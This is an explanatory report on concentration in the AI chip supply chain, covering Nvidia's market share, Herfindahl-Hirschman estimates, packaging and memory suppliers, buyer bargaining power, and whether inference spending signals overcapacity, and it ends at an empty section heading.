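# Market Concentration in AI Chips and Whether Inference Spending Reflects Competition or Overcapacity

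## What are AI chips and inference, and what counts as overcapacity?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Design, manufacturing and purchasing of these chips are each concentrated in a few companies. The largest buyers, among them Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, are spending on chips and data centres at a rate with few precedents. Much of the new capacity serves inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests.

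Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and the companies that rent out its chips argue that the spending meets existing demand, which keeps growing as people and software use models more. Sceptics argue that rivals are competing to build more capacity than customers will pay for, and that many of the chips will become outdated before they earn back their cost.

### What the chips compute

The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which Nvidia introduced in 1999 to draw images for computer games. Drawing images splits into many small calculations that can run at the same time, and so does running an AI model. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. To use it, a computer multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the input and adds up the products, billions of times over. Few of these multiplications depend on one another, so a chip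 with many simple cores finishes far sooner than a conventional processor with a few fast ones. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Review* (2026), its GPUs use tens of thousands of cores. In 2006 Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers use GPUs for work other than graphics. In 2012 researchers used GPUs to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success Nvidia describes as the "Big Bang" of AI.

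Accelerators do two kinds of work, training and inference. To train a model, a computer feeds it large amounts of text, images or other data, measures how far its output is from the right one, and adjusts the model's weights slightly. It repeats these steps many times, often for weeks. During inference the weights stay fixed, and the chips compute an answer one token (a short word or part of one) at a time. A developer pays to train a model once, but the cost of inference grows with every request. Customers pay for the answers, which is why the head of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, wrote in its *2025 Annual Report* that "if training builds models, inference drives the economic returns".

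Inference and training also need chips at different times. Users expect answers within seconds, so inference has to run when they ask, which is mostly during the working day. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, measured demand for two weeks on a platform with more than 10,000 GPUs that runs AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level and GPU utilisation fell from 74.8% to 61.4%. Tasks that users started followed the workday, whereas the 35.8% of tasks that software started automatically ran more evenly around the clock. More automation might therefore even out demand, though the automated tasks on this platform were also lighter.

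Other services have similar peaks. *WarmServe* (2025), a study of how to get models ready on chips before requests arrive, found that request records from four sources, two of them from Microsoft's Azure cloud, all follow a repeating pattern. A simple forecast based on the peaks of earlier days and recent minutes was 92.7% accurate on average.

Training runs don't keep users waiting as inference does, so an operator can often start them at night or queue them behind more urgent work. According to a technical account by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which appears in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, DeepSeek runs inference on all of its service's machines during the daytime peak and moves some of them to research and training at night. The largest training runs occupy thousands of chips without a break, so this arrangement probably suits smaller jobs better. An operator who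 cannot shift work this way must own enough chips for the busiest hour of the day, and some will sit idle at night even if the planning was perfect.

Inference and training also differ in location. CoreWeave runs inference at smaller sites near its customers, because distance adds delay, and training at larger sites, where delay matters less. It designs both types of site so that they can switch between inference and training.

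### From the chip designer to the user

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The most important foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC, which prints the circuits onto thin silicon discs called wafers and cuts the wafers into individual chips, or dies.

The dies need data quickly, because a core does no work while it waits. High-bandwidth memory supplies that data from stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, and SK Hynix of South Korea is one of Nvidia's suppliers. Joining the dies and memory stacks on a single base is a separate step called advanced packaging. TSMC does this too, using a process with the trade name CoWoS, which is described in *AI chip components documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. By May 2026,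 packaging limited chip production more than wafer manufacturing did, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

Hon Hai (Foxconn), a Taiwanese manufacturer, assembles the packaged chips into finished systems. One of Nvidia's recent designs connects 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in a liquid-cooled system. Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so the company that pays Nvidia may not be the one that ends up with the chips. Epoch AI therefore has to estimate who owns them from Nvidia's remarks to investors, analysts' figures and the buyers' capital expenditure.

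The servers go into a data centre, a building with the power supply and cooling to run them. Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana is an $11 billion campus with 2.2 gigawatts of power. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, sells computing there to the AI developer Anthropic and had about 500,000 chips running for it by October 2025. Amazon designed these chips, but Nvidia's servers also go into data centres that supply computing to AI developers. The final customer is the user, such as a programmer who asks Anthropic's model Claude to find a fault in some code. The user's subscription helps to pay for all the earlier stages.

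Companies along this chain have to commit money before they know what users will want. Nvidia tells its investors that in periods of growth it may place orders it cannot cancel, pay premiums or put down deposits to secure supply. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Demand for the chip fell but Nvidia's commitments remained, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase obligations. A policy change caused that loss, but a slump in ordinary demand could cause losses in the same way.

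### Who sells chips and who buys them

Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell merchant chips, which any buyer may order if export rules permit. A custom chip is one that a large company designs, or has a partner design, mainly for its own data centres. The trade press often calls these chips ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits). Google has developed its TPU with the chip company Broadcom since 2014, Amazon has Trainium, Microsoft has Maia, and Meta uses hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips for inference on Facebook and Instagram. Companies develop custom chips to save money, since a company that knows exactly which models it will run can leave out what they don't need. Meta still buys Nvidia's GPUs in very large numbers and uses them to train its most advanced models.

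The distinction between merchant and custom chips is becoming less clear. Google rents TPUs to cloud customers, Anthropic has committed to as many as a million of them, and Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers. A custom chip can therefore compete with Nvidia's even when one company controls its design.

Two groups of AI chip buyers matter for the question of overcapacity. Hyperscalers run data centres on the largest scale and have other large businesses to draw on. Epoch AI counts Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle among them. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle rent computing to customers, while Meta has used its own for its own products. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, so they have little other income if rents fall. They often borrow to buy the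 chips. CoreWeave had 70 megawatts of computing power in use at the end of 2023 and more than 850 at the end of 2025.

### Buying, renting and writing down a chip

Customers rent chips in two main ways. Under a committed contract, which at CoreWeave usually runs for one to six years, they reserve a fixed amount of capacity and pay for it whether or not they use it, which is known as take-or-pay. Under an on-demand contract, they pay by the hour for what they use. The rental price is the price of one chip for one hour. In May 2026, Google's on-demand rental price for Trillium, its widely available TPU, was $2.70. CoreWeave borrows against its long contracts to buy chips. Take-or-pay also shifts the risk of idle chips to the customer, because the owner can collect full rent on chips the customer doesn't use.

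Buying a chip counts as capital expenditure, so the buyer spreads its cost over the chip's useful life instead of deducting it from profit all at once. In an example from *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026), a $40,000 chip with a four-year life adds $10,000 to expenses each year. The buyer estimates the useful life, and the investor Michael Burry and others think the big technology firms' estimates are too long.

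If a chip turns out to be worth less than the accounts assume, the owner must write it down. CoreWeave uses a common test. It adds up the cash it expects a group of assets to generate over the rest of their life, and if the total is less than their book value, it records a loss and lowers that value to what the assets would sell for today. The total is undiscounted, so a dollar in five years counts as much as a dollar now. Chips can therefore pass the test even if their rate of return is lower than the interest rate on the loan that paid for them. CoreWeave reported no material write-downs for 2023, 2024 or 2025, but this is only weak evidence that its chips will be profitable.

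### Three meanings of overcapacity

People who warn of overcapacity may mean any of three things, and evidence against one does not necessarily rule out the others. Idle capacity means chips a company owns that do no useful work. Unprofitable capacity means chips that are in use but do not earn back their full cost, including the cost of capital. Over-investment means more capacity than would be best for society, even if every chip is in use.

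A hypothetical example shows the difference. A company buys 1,000 chips for $40 million and expects them to last four years. Its annual costs are $15 million: $10 million in depreciation, $3 million for power, space and staff, and $2 million in interest. The chips offer 8.76 million hours a year, so if customers rent every hour, the company breaks even at about $1.71 per hour. It expected to charge $2.50, but by the time it opens, several rivals have opened too and the rental price is $1.50. Even with every chip rented day and night, the company brings in $13.1 million and loses $1.9 million a year.

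The company will keep the chips running as long as the price stays above the running costs of about 34 cents an hour, because anything above that helps to pay the lenders. The data centre therefore stays full at those prices, however large the loss. Rajgopal makes the same point about real chips, arguing that an investment does not necessarily earn enough just because old chips still work.

Idle hours do not necessarily mean a loss. At the planned price of $2.50, the company covers its costs once it sells about 69% of the hours, so it could break even with the chips idle for most of the night. If it sold only 60%, it would take in $13.1 million, the same as when it sells every hour at $1.50, and lose the same amount.

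A loss in a single year does not prove overcapacity either. CoreWeave lost $1.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of $5.1 billion, but it had $60.7 billion of contracted work still to deliver. It more than doubled its active power that year, and a company growing that fast pays for much of its expansion before customers start paying to use it. To know whether its capacity is unprofitable, one would have to compare the chips' revenue and costs over their whole life.

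For over-investment, suppose instead that the new company does well. It wins its customers from an equally good older data centre of the same size, charging $2.00 an hour and making a profit of $2.5 million a year. The older owner fills the gap with jobs that are worth only 50 cents an hour to the people who run them. Every chip in both buildings is busy and the newcomer makes money. But the new building has added only these low-value jobs, worth about $4.4 million a year, at a cost of $15 million a year. Occupancy figures can reveal idle capacity, and comparing rental prices with costs can reveal unprofitable capacity. Over-investment does not show up in the newcomer's accounts, and finding it requires estimating what customers would have done without the second data centre.

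## How concentrated is the supply of AI chips?

The price of chips largely determines what a data centre has to earn. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 chips, depreciation and interest made up $12 million of the $15 million annual cost. If the chips had cost half as much, the company would have broken even at about $1.03 per chip-hour instead of $1.71. Buyers of AI chips have few alternatives, which can let sellers keep prices far above their costs. Nvidia sells most of the chips, TSMC packages nearly all the high-end ones, and three companies make the memory.

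### Why estimates of Nvidia's share differ

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the AI chip market in 2026 run from about 70% to 86%. The lower figure comes from Tom's Hardware, which does not specify whether it measures revenue, the number of chips or computing power. The choice of measure matters mainly because Google and Amazon keep many custom chips for their own data centres and never sell them.

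Suppose Nvidia sells a million chips for $40,000 each, and Google obtains a million equally powerful TPUs for its own use, paying its suppliers $15,000 for each. Nvidia then accounts for half of the chips and computing power. Its share of spending is 73%, because the price of its chips includes its profit, while the cost of the TPUs includes no profit for Google. If an estimate counts only chips sold by the companies that design them, Nvidia has the whole market.

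Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025, about 6% of what Nvidia's data centre customers spent. Yet at the end of that year, Google held more AI computing power than any other company because of its TPUs, according to Epoch AI.

Nvidia's share of revenue also depends on which of its products count. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) puts the market for AI processors and accelerators, including custom chips, at $58 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* lists Nvidia's data centre revenue for roughly the same months as $51.2 billion, which is 88% of that market. But $8.2 billion of that revenue came from networking, the equipment that connects chips to each other, and without it the share falls to 74%. Nvidia's quarter also ended almost a month after the calendar quarter, when its revenue was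 growing 22% a quarter. Adjusting for this difference in timing lowers the share to about 69%.

The same accounts and market total can therefore produce nearly the whole range of published estimates. Figures of 81% or 86% probably include networking or leave out some custom chips. TechInsights also has to estimate the value of chips that have no selling price, and a higher value would lower Nvidia's share.

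Counting units avoids that problem. A forecast in Tom's Hardware puts servers with custom chips at 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. The forecast growth rates, 44.6% for custom chips and 16.1% for merchant GPUs, imply that the share was about 24% in 2025. The forecast also implies that Nvidia's share of servers in 2026 will be below 72%, since AMD and others sell merchant chips too. However, counting units gives weak and powerful chips equal weight. Amazon's Trainium3 performs about 2,500 trillion low-precision operations per second, half as many as Nvidia's Blackwell.

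Epoch AI compares chips by converting each into a number of H100s, an older Nvidia model, according to its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. By this measure, Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power. The total includes chips from Google, Amazon and Huawei, but not the much smaller numbers that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Peak speed is only a rough guide to useful work. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimates that Google's TPUs sustain about 90% of their peak on transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, compared with 70–80% for GPUs. If so, Google's latest TPU does slightly more work than an Nvidia Blackwell chip despite its lower peak speed.

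Packaging capacity is another physical measure of concentration. Almost all high-end accelerators, including those that are never sold, need TSMC's CoWoS process, and Nvidia has secured about 60% of CoWoS capacity for 2026.

| Measure | Nvidia's share | Does it count custom chips that are never sold? |
|---|---|---|
| General estimate for 2026, Tom's Hardware | about 70% | Not stated |
| Data centre revenue with networking, late 2025, against TechInsights' market total | 88% | Yes, at an unstated value |
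| The same without networking | 69–74% | Yes, at an unstated value |
| AI servers shipped, 2026 forecast | below 72% | Yes |
| CoWoS packaging capacity, 2026 | about 60% | Yes |
| Computing power, Epoch AI | more than half | Google's and Amazon's, but not Meta's or Microsoft's |

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of ten equal-sized companies scores 1,000. Squaring gives large companies much more weight than small ones.

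With a 70% share, Nvidia alone contributes 4,900 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares of all companies. The other 30% of the market adds 900 points if one rival holds all of it and almost nothing if many small companies divide it, so the total is between 4,900 and 5,800. With an 81% share, Nvidia contributes 6,561 points and the total is at most 6,922.

Under the 2023 merger guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a market is highly concentrated if its HHI exceeds 1,800. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told staff in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in effect. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold at 2,500. Nvidia's share alone adds more than 1,800 points to the HHI if it is above about 42%, and more than 2,500 if it is above 50%, so every measure in the table puts the market over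 both thresholds.

The guidelines apply to mergers, and a high HHI is not illegal. In a highly concentrated market, the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two companies' shares. If Nvidia had 70% of the market, buying a rival with just 1% would add 140 points.

An HHI also depends on which countries the market includes. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter after October 2026, reported in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, assumes no revenue from data centre computing chips in China. Huawei sells few if any Ascend chips outside China, and Epoch AI assigns all Ascend chips to Chinese customers. Buyers in China therefore choose among different sellers than buyers elsewhere, and Nvidia's share outside China is probably somewhat higher than its worldwide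 share.

It is harder to decide whether custom chips belong in the market. Economists usually define a market by asking whether a small, lasting price increase would drive away so many buyers that the increase would be unprofitable. Google can order more of its own TPUs if Nvidia raises prices, so the two chips compete for Google's orders. A hospital that wants chips in its own building has not been able to buy TPUs, although it could rent them through Google's cloud. Nvidia's share is therefore higher among some buyers than others.

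### Nvidia's revenue and margin

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centre products brought in $107.6 billion, or 93% of the total. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing, splits data centre revenue into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises.

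In the previous quarter, hyperscalers bought $48.7 billion and customers beyond the hyperscalers bought $40.3 billion (S&P Global, 2026). The hyperscalers' share therefore rose from 55% that quarter to 56% in the next. Nvidia's finance chief said that about half of the company's data center business in the earlier quarter came from customers beyond the hyperscalers (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*), but their share was 45%. Nvidia does not report revenue from training and inference separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), so we cannot tell from its accounts how concentrated the supply of inference chips is.

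Nvidia's gross margin for the quarter, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, was 74.8%, so its prices were on average about four times its production costs. The margin had been 75.0% in the previous quarter and 72.5% in the quarter to July 2025, before revenue more than doubled.

Economists measure market power in a similar way with the Lerner index, which is the price minus the cost of making one more unit, divided by the price. It is zero under perfect competition, where rivals push the price down to that cost. For a company that sets its price to maximise profit, the index equals one divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales the company loses when it raises its price by 1%. An index of 0.75 implies an elasticity of about 1.3. A company whose customers could switch easily might have an elasticity of 5, which would limit its margin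 to 20%.

Gross margin differs from the Lerner index, and it leaves out the cost of designing chips, which Nvidia must recover from its sales. But that cost is small relative to revenue. Operating expenses, including research, came to $9.2 billion in the quarter, and Nvidia still kept 67% of its revenue as operating income.

A shortage can also raise margins without any market power. If many small companies sold identical chips and could not make more, buyers would bid up the price, and each seller would earn a high margin even though none controlled the price. Packaging capacity has limited the output of AI chips, so part of Nvidia's margin may come from scarcity. That part should shrink as supply grows. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity almost doubled during 2025 and Nvidia's margin did not shrink, but demand was also growing quickly, so this does not show how much of the margin comes from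 scarcity.

Changes in the margin are also hard to interpret, because Nvidia increasingly sells whole racks, which include memory, networking and other parts with different margins. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, a margin of 75%. If Nvidia adds $10,000 of other parts and charges exactly what they cost, it makes the same $30,000 profit, but its margin drops to 60%. The 71–72% margin Nvidia expects next quarter may therefore reflect costlier parts rather than stronger competition. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing for the next financial year. If Nvidia can pass on these costs and lose few orders, that will be better evidence of market power than the level of its margin.

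### Factories, packaging and memory

TSMC's position in manufacturing is even stronger than Nvidia's in design. Analysts often estimate that it has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced chips. Because that figure may include an older generation of technology, Epoch AI uses a range of 85% to 95% for the generations in current AI chips. At those shares, TSMC alone would contribute 7,225 to 9,025 points to the HHI.

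Epoch AI uses this share to work out how much of the world's output goes into AI chips. It first divides TSMC's revenue from each generation of wafers by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned $8.0 billion from 3-nanometre wafers at about $20,000 each, which implies 400,000 wafers. Dividing by the 90% share gives a world total of about 445,000. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000 for TSMC in the same quarter, which is close to Epoch AI's 400,000.

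Epoch AI estimates demand for silicon, packaging and memory by multiplying the number of chips each designer sold by the amount of each input in a chip. It dates this demand earlier than the sales because factories use the parts weeks before the finished chip reaches a customer. It assumes that two-thirds of the packaging for a quarter's sales took place in the quarter before. It also adds chips that Nvidia had made but not yet sold. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, including raw materials and unfinished chips.

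Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies, the part of the chip that does the calculations. Makers of phones, computers and other products use most of the other dies. An AI chip designer that needs more dies can therefore compete for wafers that would otherwise go into phones. But the four companies already use most of the packaging and memory, so until suppliers expand, one designer can get more only if another gets less.

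For 2026, Tom's Hardware lists about 595,000 CoWoS wafers for Nvidia, 150,000 for Broadcom and 105,000 for AMD, or 60%, 15% and 11% of the total. These shares give an HHI of roughly 3,950 to 4,140 among the companies that order packaging, though Broadcom orders on behalf of several customers, including Google and Meta. The shares imply a total of around one million wafers, or an average of 83,000 a month. That is close to Epoch AI's capacity estimates of 65,000–75,000 a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware also mentions a target of 120,000–130,000 a month. If TSMC reaches it, Nvidia's rivals will have more capacity to compete for.

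Companies that design custom chips usually need a partner to turn the design into something a factory can make, and Broadcom and Marvell have about 95% of this business. Even if they split it equally, the HHI would be above 4,500.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only makers of high-bandwidth memory. With three sellers, the HHI is at least 3,333, its value when all three are the same size. Micron earned nearly $2 billion from this memory in the quarter to August 2025. Epoch AI puts the world market at $7.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $9.5 billion in the third, so Micron's share was between a fifth and a quarter. The market grew from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025.

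Memory is also the largest cost in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic dies stayed at 13–14%. Memory makers receive more than twice as much of this money as TSMC, although TSMC has a far larger share of its own market. Memory's share of spending rose partly because chips now contain more of it. Amazon's Trainium3, for instance, has 1.5 times as much as the chip it replaced.

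A high market share does not determine which company in the supply chain earns the most. A 3-nanometre wafer yields dozens of accelerator dies, so at $20,000 per wafer each die costs well under $1,000. Nvidia may sell the finished chip for tens of thousands of dollars, and it keeps most of the difference even though another company has a near-monopoly on making the die.

### The buyers

Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, Meta for about 13%, Amazon and Google for about 9% each, and Oracle for 7–8%. Epoch AI started from Nvidia's statements to investors that large cloud companies made up about half of its data centre revenue. Bloomberg analysts had estimated individual companies' shares up to January 2025, and the research firm Omdia had counted 485,000 chips going to Microsoft and 224,000 to Meta in 2024.

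Epoch AI then checked the shares against each buyer's capital expenditure. If Meta's share had stayed at its 2024 level of 11%, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending in 2025, even as Meta was investing more in AI. Epoch AI considered this unlikely and raised its estimate of Meta's share. Its figures for Amazon and Google are less certain because both companies also spend heavily on their own chips.

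If no other buyer is larger than Oracle, these shares give a buyer-side HHI between 830 and 1,130, well below the 1,800 threshold and far below the sellers' score. Five companies make most of the purchases, but none is as important to Nvidia as Nvidia is to the market. But the index may understate the hyperscalers' influence because they also rent chips from neoclouds, whose purchases count separately.

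Google accounts for less than half as much of Nvidia's revenue as Microsoft does, but when custom chips are included, it owned the most computing power at the end of 2025, ahead of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Google may not have used the most, because Epoch AI counts a chip as belonging to the company whose data centre holds it. TPUs that Google rents to customers therefore count as Google's, and the Trainium chips that run Anthropic's models count as Amazon's.

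### How a few large buyers bargain with Nvidia

When a few buyers face a dominant seller, the price depends on what each side could do without a deal. Suppose a chip costs Nvidia $10,000 to make and will earn its buyer $60,000 after running costs. Any price in between leaves both better off. If the two sides negotiate equally well and neither has an alternative, they might split the $50,000 gain evenly, at a price of $35,000.

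Now suppose the buyer is Google and can get a TPU that does the same work for $25,000. Google will not pay Nvidia more than that, so only $15,000 above Nvidia's cost is left to divide, and an equal split gives a price of $17,500. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called the ability of large buyers to hold down a strong seller's prices countervailing power. Google does have such an alternative, and it estimates that its latest TPU costs it 44% less to own and run than an Nvidia system. Smaller buyers have no chips of their own and may not get the discount, so a neocloud might still pay $35,000.

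A shortage weakens the bargaining power of large buyers. If other customers are waiting to pay $35,000, Nvidia loses nothing by refusing Google's $17,500. Google could fall back on its own chips, called TPUs, but they need the same scarce packaging and memory as Nvidia's. Once Google has used up its allocation of these, it has to buy its next chip from Nvidia at the going price. An industry analyst cited by Epoch AI argues that a limited supply of TPUs has forced Google to buy Nvidia's GPUs in large quantities. Google's cloud customers also ask for Nvidia's GPUs.

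The available evidence on prices fits this account. Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers pay less than Nvidia's average customer, but adjusts for this only slightly. Nvidia's margin has also stayed near 75%, even though hyperscalers provide more than half of its data centre revenue.

High prices also limit how much buyers build. The memory makers and TSMC each charge more than their costs, and Nvidia adds its own margin on top. Economists call this double marginalisation. Buyers pay more and purchase less than they would if one company owned the whole chain and added a single margin. At $40,000 per chip, a company will turn down projects that would be profitable at $20,000. Concentration among the sellers thus works against overcapacity, but a company that designs its own chips avoids Nvidia's margin and can profitably build more.

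Large buyers would gain the most from a slump in demand. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, and these could turn into losses if demand fell. A company that buys a fifth of Nvidia's data centre products could then use that risk to ask for a much lower price. Companies that had already bought chips at the old price would face rivals with cheaper ones.

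## What protects Nvidia's position, and what could weaken it?

Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% gives its customers a strong reason to look for another supplier, and other chip companies a strong reason to become one. Scarcity explains part of the margin. But Nvidia's software, the way it sells its hardware, the pace of its releases and its contracts with suppliers also make leaving slow or expensive, even for a buyer who has found a cheaper chip.

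### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

CUDA consists of programming tools and a large collection of ready-made routines that run only on Nvidia's GPUs. Most AI developers never write CUDA code and instead use PyTorch, a free framework in which one line can multiply two large matrices. For each operation, PyTorch calls a routine known as a kernel, which splits the work among the chip's cores and controls when to fetch numbers from memory. Nvidia's engineers have tuned such kernels for almost twenty years.

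PyTorch also runs on AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs, so a simple program may need few changes to run there. Switching is harder for a team that has written its own kernels to gain speed, for example by merging several steps so that the chip reads its memory only once. The team has to rewrite and retune those kernels for the new chip. It also has to check that the model still gives the same answers, because chips round numbers differently. Nvidia's licence forbids users to reverse-engineer compiled CUDA programs to translate them for other companies' chips. AMD offers a tool that converts the source code instead, but the team still has to tune the result.

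Most of this is a one-off cost, so it matters less to large buyers. Suppose a move takes 20 engineers one year, costs $10 million and cuts chip spending by 30%. A company that spends $1 billion a year on chips recovers the cost in 12 days. A company that spends $5 million a year needs almost seven years, by which time its chips may be obsolete. A small company would probably have less code to move, but it is also less likely to employ anyone who can move it.

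CUDA also benefits from its own popularity. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and its chief executive until November 2026, said in August that nearly all open models, whose weights anyone can download, run on Nvidia's chips (FactSet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Developers test a new model first on the chips that most of its users own, which gives the next user a reason to buy the same chips.

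Several well-funded companies have struggled to build an alternative to Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel cut its shipment goals for the Gaudi 3 accelerator by more than 30% in 2024, and that immature software held the chip back. Microsoft's first Maia chip never ran AI services at scale. Tesla disbanded the team behind its Dojo training chip in 2025. These failures had different causes, and only Intel's was clearly due to software. AI coding tools may lower the software barrier, because they work well on tasks with a clear test, and a programmer can test a rewritten kernel by comparing its output with the original's.

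### Whole racks and yearly releases

Nvidia increasingly sells NVL72 racks, in which a fast connection called NVLink lets 72 GPUs work on one model almost as if they were a single chip. Large models need this because their weights do not fit in one chip's memory, and the chips must exchange results for every token. A rival therefore has to match not only the processor but also the connections, the cooling and the software that coordinates the rack. Blackwood notes that networking, memory, power and utilisation increasingly determine how much useful work a cloud operator gets from an installation.

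Nvidia also earns more by selling more of the system. According to FactSet's transcript, its potential revenue from each gigawatt of data centre capacity rose from about $18 billion with its Hopper generation to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, which began shipping in August 2026. Huang said a gigawatt cost about $30 billion in total five years ago and costs $60 billion now. The revenue and cost dates do not match exactly, but the figures suggest Nvidia's share of the cost has grown from roughly 60% to two-thirds.

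A customer may prefer a system that one company has tested as a whole. Huang said that customers can still mix Nvidia's parts with others, but that most lack the skill or the desire. Whether customers can mix parts matters because selling a tested system is ordinary business, but a dominant company that forces buyers of one product to take another may be breaking competition law.

Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, lists Vera Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. This pace hurts rivals because a chip takes years to design. Suppose a competitor starts work on a chip twice as good as Nvidia's current one and delivers it two years later. If Nvidia improves its own chips by 50% a year, they will be 2.25 times as good by then, which is better than the competitor's new chip.

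The size of each improvement is harder to establish. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin produces 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell Ultra and cuts the cost per token by a factor of 35. But if a gigawatt of equipment costs 1.6 times as much and produces 30 times as many tokens, the equipment cost per token falls by a factor of only about 19. The two claims probably come from different workloads, and a buyer running other models may see a smaller gain.

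A yearly release schedule is also of little use to customers unless they can install each generation quickly. Hyperscalers took about a month to bring Vera Rubin into production, half the time Grace Blackwell required, according to Kerravala. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive when Huang resigned in November 2026. Kerravala thinks Nvidia has shown it can carry out its existing plans without Huang, but not who will set its direction after that. Rivals are speeding up too. In March 2026, Meta announced four new generations of its MTIA chip for use through 2027, about one every six months.

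### Buying suppliers' output in advance

Nvidia's supply commitments, which rose by 40% to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, are promises to buy components and manufacturing capacity over several years. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter at a gross margin of 71–72%, which implies about $37 billion in production costs. If all the commitments went towards these costs, they would cover more than two and a half years of production at that rate, or less time if Nvidia grows as fast as it expects.

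Long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron made up most of the previous quarter's $279 billion in Nvidia supply commitments, according to 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원*. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, reports that Nvidia is also reserving capacity at nearly every stage of the supply chain through 2028.

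Orders like these secure delivery because suppliers are wary of building factories for demand that may vanish. A packaging plant takes years to build and is worth little without orders. When Nvidia promises to buy the output and pays part of the price in advance, the supplier takes less risk and builds sooner. Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) gives several examples. Nvidia's agreements with the packaging company Amkor total nearly $3 billion and include prepayments. Another packaging company, SPIL, is adding production lines in Taiwan with billions of dollars from Nvidia. Kinsus, which makes the substrates that chips sit on, plans to increase its capacity dedicated to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times by the third quarter of 2028.

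The same orders can leave less capacity for rivals even if suppliers expand. Suppose Nvidia uses 600,000 of the world's 1 million wafers of packaging capacity one year, and total capacity grows to 1.4 million the next. If Nvidia then reserves 900,000, its rivals get 500,000, 100,000 more than before, even though Nvidia's share has grown. If it reserves 1.1 million, they get only 300,000 and have to cut production, however good their chips are. The harm to rivals depends on how much capacity Nvidia's orders leave them and on how much of the total exists only because Nvidia paid for it.

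Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* (November 2026) argues that Nvidia's buying effectively denies rivals enough production capacity at TSMC and other contractors. Kress has defended the commitments as essential for building Vera Rubin, and the demand figures support her explanation. In August, customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's sales would double in its next financial year, while Nvidia expected its supply to allow growth of about 70%, later raised to 75%. A company hoarding capacity only to keep it from rivals would order more than it could use, and Nvidia appears to have ordered less. However, Nvidia is the source for these forecasts, and customers who fear a shortage may ask for more than they need.

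Even if Nvidia needs all the parts it orders, its orders can leave competitors short. The forecast that servers with custom chips would grow almost three times as fast as those with merchant GPUs in 2026 suggests that rivals were still getting parts, but it predates the largest increases in Nvidia's commitments. Better evidence would be how many chips Google, Amazon and AMD deliver in 2027 and 2028, compared with how many their customers ordered.

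### Is inference easier to move than training?

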